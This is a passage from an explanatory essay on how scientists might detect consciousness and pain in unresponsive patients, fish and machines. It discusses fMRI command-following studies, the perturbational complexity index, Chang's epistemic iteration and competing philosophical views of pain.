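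### Following commands without moving

In 2006, Owen's team reported scanning a woman with this diagnosis while asking her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then to rest. At other times, they asked her to imagine walking through her house. The tennis instruction produced activity in an area involved in imagining coordinated movements, and the house instruction produced activity in one involved in navigation. Her responses were statistically indistinguishable from those of 12 healthy volunteers.

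Critics suggested the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, answered that automatic responses to words usually last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The woman's responses lasted the full 30 seconds and occurred in the areas the imagery tasks require. They also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without any instructions, and found no sustained activity. One volunteer is a weak control, but the length and location of the woman's responses are strong evidence that she was following instructions.

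Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, used tests like this at six centres. Of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded on fMRI, scalp recordings or both. About half of the 60 had already shown some other sign of awareness. The proportion who responded ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, partly because the centres recruited different patients and used different tasks.

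A failed test shows very little. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who did visibly follow commands or speak, and 69 failed. The tasks require minutes of concentration, and the researchers designed the analysis to avoid false positives, which makes false negatives more likely. Hawkins describes a woman from an earlier study who failed a similar test and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

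If a patient can follow commands, researchers can get a report from her by asking her to imagine one thing for "yes" and another for "no". A doctor could then ask whether her hand hurts. But this works only for patients who can understand the question and keep up the effort, and someone could be in pain without being able to do either.

### A measure that asks nothing of the patient

Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced a measure called the *perturbational complexity index*. It requires no task, and researchers calculate it in four steps:

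1. *Stimulate.* They use a magnetic coil to send brief pulses into one part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and record the response through electrodes on the scalp for about 300 milliseconds.
2. *Map.* They estimate where in the cortex the response occurred and make a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment. A cell contains 1 if the pulse produced significant activity there and then, and 0 if it did not.
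3. *Compress.* A computer reads through the grid and counts the pieces that it can't copy from what it has already read. A string that alternates 0101 needs only three pieces however long it is, whereas an irregular string keeps requiring new ones.
4. *Adjust.* They divide the count by roughly what they would expect from a random grid of the same size with the same proportion of 1s. Otherwise, a grid might seem simple only because it was nearly empty.

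This is close to Dennett's test for a pattern in the printed dots, except that here a high score means the grid is hard to compress. The score can be low for two reasons. When Casali's team stimulated a volunteer in deep sleep, a weaker pulse produced a brief response near the coil, so most of the grid was empty. A stronger pulse produced a response across much of the cortex, but the areas behaved so similarly that the grid was repetitive. The volunteer scored 0.51 awake, but only 0.21 and 0.23 in the two sleep tests.

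| Condition | Range of the index |
|---|---|
| Healthy people, awake | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Healthy people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Six vegetative patients | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Six minimally conscious patients | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Two locked-in patients, who were aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes | 0.51 to 0.62 |

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set a threshold on this index using 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious and unconscious conditions perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than the same result in new people would be, because the researchers had chosen the threshold to fit this group. The threshold also identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients. Sinitsyn,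 Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, applied it unchanged to new patients in Moscow and identified 11 of 12.

The results are much harder to interpret in patients who show no awareness. Nine of the 43 vegetative patients in Casarotto and colleagues' study scored above the threshold, as did four of the 11 in Moscow. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of those four. One had become minimally conscious, and the other two had not improved. The index may have been wrong about those two, or they may have been conscious but unable to show it.

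The anaesthetic ketamine provides a partial check, because people under it do not respond but can describe their experiences later. Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) found that the index stayed high under ketamine and that, on waking, everyone given ketamine reported long, vivid dreams. The index was low under propofol and xenon, and people given those drugs reported nothing. But they may have had experiences and forgotten them. If so, some of the low scores that researchers used to set the threshold came from people who were conscious. A high score is therefore better evidence that someone is conscious than a low score is that they are not.

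The index grew out of ideas that are also central to integrated information theory, but someone who rejects that theory can still use the index, because its record with people who can report does not depend on why it works. This suits a methodological instrumentalist. The main practical obstacle is that the standard version requires at least 60 electrodes and complicated analysis, though the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes a simpler version that is nearly as sensitive.

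But even with a perfect index of this kind, the woman's doctors could not tell from her score whether her hand hurts, because people who are awake and comfortable score high, as do people dreaming under ketamine.

### Waiting for a theory to win

Mckilliam examines two ways to extend measurement to cases like hers. One is to test theories of consciousness on people who can report until a single theory prevails, and then use that theory to judge the other cases.

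The winning theory might not answer the question. Global workspace theory was designed to distinguish conscious from unconscious states in people, and does not specify how simple a workspace can be. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of a garden snail, whose nervous system spreads information widely enough to coordinate its actions. The theory doesn't settle whether this amounts to a workspace. The neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory has the opposite limitation. Under it, a creature is conscious if it has a model of itself that combines its bodily needs with information about its surroundings, but it is unclear which of a person's perceptions this would make conscious.

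There may also be no winning theory. Broadcasting information, integrating it and monitoring one's own mental states are all real processes, so researchers could keep making discoveries about each without showing which one produces experience. The cases that would best separate the theories are also those in which nobody knows whether there is any experience, so researchers will tend to interpret the results using their preferred theory, which may deepen their disagreement. Mckilliam adds that even if a later generation agreed, it might be because they had similar training and went to the same conferences.

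### How people learned to measure temperature

The other way is to improve the measurements step by step. Mckilliam's model is the history of the thermometer as told by the philosopher Hasok Chang, who calls the process *epistemic iteration*. In simplified form, it went like this:

1. People could tell hot from cold only by touch.
2. They noticed that fluids expanded when they felt hotter and shrank when they felt colder.
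3. The best explanation was that one thing, temperature, caused both the sensations and the expansion.
4. They could then use the fluid to measure things that were too hot to touch, such as boiling water.
5. They could also use it to correct the sense of touch. If a bowl of water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, a thermometer gives one reading for both.

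People began by trusting their sensations of heat, used them to build thermometers, and then trusted the thermometers over some of those sensations. They did not need a theory of heat before they started.

Researchers might do the same with consciousness, starting with cases in which people clearly report seeing or not seeing something, and looking for abilities that come and go with those reports. For example, people told not to use a word that is flashed to them can usually avoid it if they saw it, but not if a mask kept them from seeing it. People also seem to need conscious perception to realise quickly that a learned pattern no longer holds. A good explanation would be that one kind of brain processing makes these abilities possible and also feels like something. Researchers could then look for the abilities in creatures that cannot report.

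Other evidence could also correct some reports. People who say they have mental images tend to show other signs of them, such as changes in pupil size and stronger fear when reading a frightening story. If someone reported vivid images but showed none of these signs, Mckilliam thinks the best explanation might be that the report was unreliable.

The comparison with temperature may fail because thermometer makers had only one thing to find. Researchers may find several things near consciousness, and which one they reach may depend on where they start. Mckilliam illustrates this with Newton's method for solving equations, in which each answer provides the next guess. To solve x² = 4, the method replaces a guess x with the average of x and 4/x. Starting from 1, it gives 2.5, then 2.05, and approaches 2. Starting from −1, it gives −2.5, then −2.05, and approaches −2, so more steps improve each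 answer without making the two agree.

Even when people can report what they see, researchers disagree about whether to start from their reports or from their correct guesses. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they do better than chance when asked to guess what is there. Matthias Michel thinks their reports are a good reason to distrust the guessing test in this case. Ian Phillips thinks they have faint conscious vision and are cautious about saying so. Starting from reports may lead researchers to identify consciousness with information that is widely available in the brain, while starting from correct guesses may lead them to identify it with sensory processing.

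People trust a thermometer over a hand because they want to know the temperature of the water, but a doctor who asks about pain wants to know about the feeling. An instrument might correct someone's memory of a pain or their use of a ten-point scale, but it is hard to see how it could show that a hand doesn't hurt when it clearly does. So people may never be able to trust a pain meter over the sensation as completely as they trust a thermometer.

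### A fish and a machine

Whether a hooked fish suffers is a good test of both approaches. On Merker's theory, fish are likely to be conscious if they have the right sort of self-model, whereas workspace theory gives no clear answer until someone decides how much of a workspace is enough. The step-by-step approach would let researchers run an experiment. Mckilliam imagines one showing that fish can override primed responses and quickly notice when a learned pattern reverses, and that masking the stimulus removes these abilities, as it does in people. Mckilliam thinks this would be compelling evidence that fish have the kind of processing that feels like something in us.

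If fish have abilities that people have only when they consciously see something, that seems to be evidence about what fish see, but not about whether a hook hurts them. To study pain in the same way, researchers would have to find abilities that people have only when they feel pain, and then look for those in fish.

The same method is less convincing for an artificial system. If a fish has a group of abilities that go with consciousness in people, a shared kind of processing is a natural explanation. But engineers could train a machine to have each ability separately, and a language model has learned from human writing how people talk about pain.

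Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, set aside what consciousness is and ask which features of a system go with which experiences. They distinguish five levels where those features might lie: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the living organism, and the organism together with its environment. They then combine the evidence at each level with a person's confidence that the level is the one that matters. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions, not how likely such systems are to be conscious. Scientists can therefore postpone asking what consciousness is, but they still need to know which features matter, and they have learned about those features mainly from humans.

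Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, think that researchers have to settle the metaphysics first. They imagine having to unplug either a machine that begs to stay on or the incubator of a premature baby who cannot speak. They hold that experience is fundamental and that only living bodies can be subjects of it, so the machine feels nothing and we should save the baby. Most people would save the baby, but they don't need this metaphysics to do so, because a baby's nervous system is much more like those of people who can tell us they hurt than the machine is. The verdict on the machine depends much more on whether experience requires life, as Bekkers and Ciaunica claim.

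### Four verdicts on one patient

Suppose the woman with the burned hand fails the tennis test but scores 0.45 on the complexity index. Her doctors want to know whether it hurts when the nurse changes the dressing.

A strict instrumentalist would ask what they could predict by assuming that a patient is in pain. The assumption might help them predict whether her pulse will rise, or what she will say if she recovers. If it made no difference to any prediction, they would say there was no further fact about whether she was in pain.

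A methodological instrumentalist can say there may well be such a fact. The index suggests she is conscious, and burns hurt nearly all conscious people, so she may well be in pain. Her doctors can act on this without deciding what pain is.

If pain is a brain state, as some physicalists hope to show, then whether a silent patient is in pain is a question about her brain. A chemist who knows that water is H₂O can test a liquid without drinking it, and a neuroscientist who knew which brain state was pain could look for it in someone who can't speak. This is an advantage of reduction over a list of correlations. The patient's silence need not be evidence that she isn't in pain, since even Lewis's definition allows for pains that people cannot show. But if different brain states can be pain in different people, her injury might have left her with one that nobody has looked for. Researchers would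 also have needed other people's reports to identify the state.

Someone who thinks that pain has subjective properties would say that nobody can fully understand the pain of a patient who cannot report it without having felt something like it, as her nurse probably has from burning a hand. This does not imply that nobody can know she is in pain. Howell would add that the physical facts determine whether she is. A dualist would need a law connecting brain states with pains, but could apply it to her as well as to anyone else.

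### Could she be suffering without anyone finding out?

Three of these positions allow the doctors to be wrong about the woman even if they never discover their mistake. It is less clear whether a strict instrumentalist can say that she might be suffering undetected.

In many cases, a strict instrumentalist can account for pain that nobody has detected yet. They can take "she might be in pain" to mean that a better test might reveal signs of pain, or that the patient might describe it if she recovers. The woman who failed the earlier scan, for example, later said she had been trying to do the task, though nobody had detected this at the time.

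But some patients die without recovering, and others recover without remembering. The strict instrumentalist's best reply is that to say the woman is suffering now is to say that she would report a hurting hand if someone restored her speech at this moment. This reply works well for a locked-in patient, since only the ability to speak is missing.

The reply works less well for the woman with the brain injury. An operation that restored her speech might also make her conscious, so what she said afterwards would not show what she had felt before. A burned baby would say nothing even if it had full control of its mouth, because it has no words for pain. And if it is true that the woman would say her hand hurt if she could speak, something about her present state presumably makes it true. A strict instrumentalist who accepts this comes close to admitting that "pain" names a real state, which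 strict instrumentalists deny.

They could instead recommend treating her as if she were in pain because it is a good policy. Hawkins supports what Matthew Braddock calls "precautionary personhood", the principle that when we are in doubt we should assume a patient is conscious, because neglecting a conscious person is worse than caring needlessly for an unconscious one. A strict instrumentalist can value some effects of this policy, such as comfort for her family and perhaps a better recovery. But its main purpose is to spare her pain that nobody else may ever know about, and the instrumentalist cannot count that as a benefit unless there is a fact about whether she is in pain.

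This could change her treatment. Hawkins thinks doctors should strongly consider pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, but notes that it can conflict with keeping them alert for rehabilitation. Suppose a painkiller would slightly delay the woman's recovery, and she will remember nothing of this week either way. If no test or later report could reveal whether the dressing had hurt, a strict instrumentalist has no reason to accept the delay for her sake, but a methodological instrumentalist does, because the dressing may be hurting her now.
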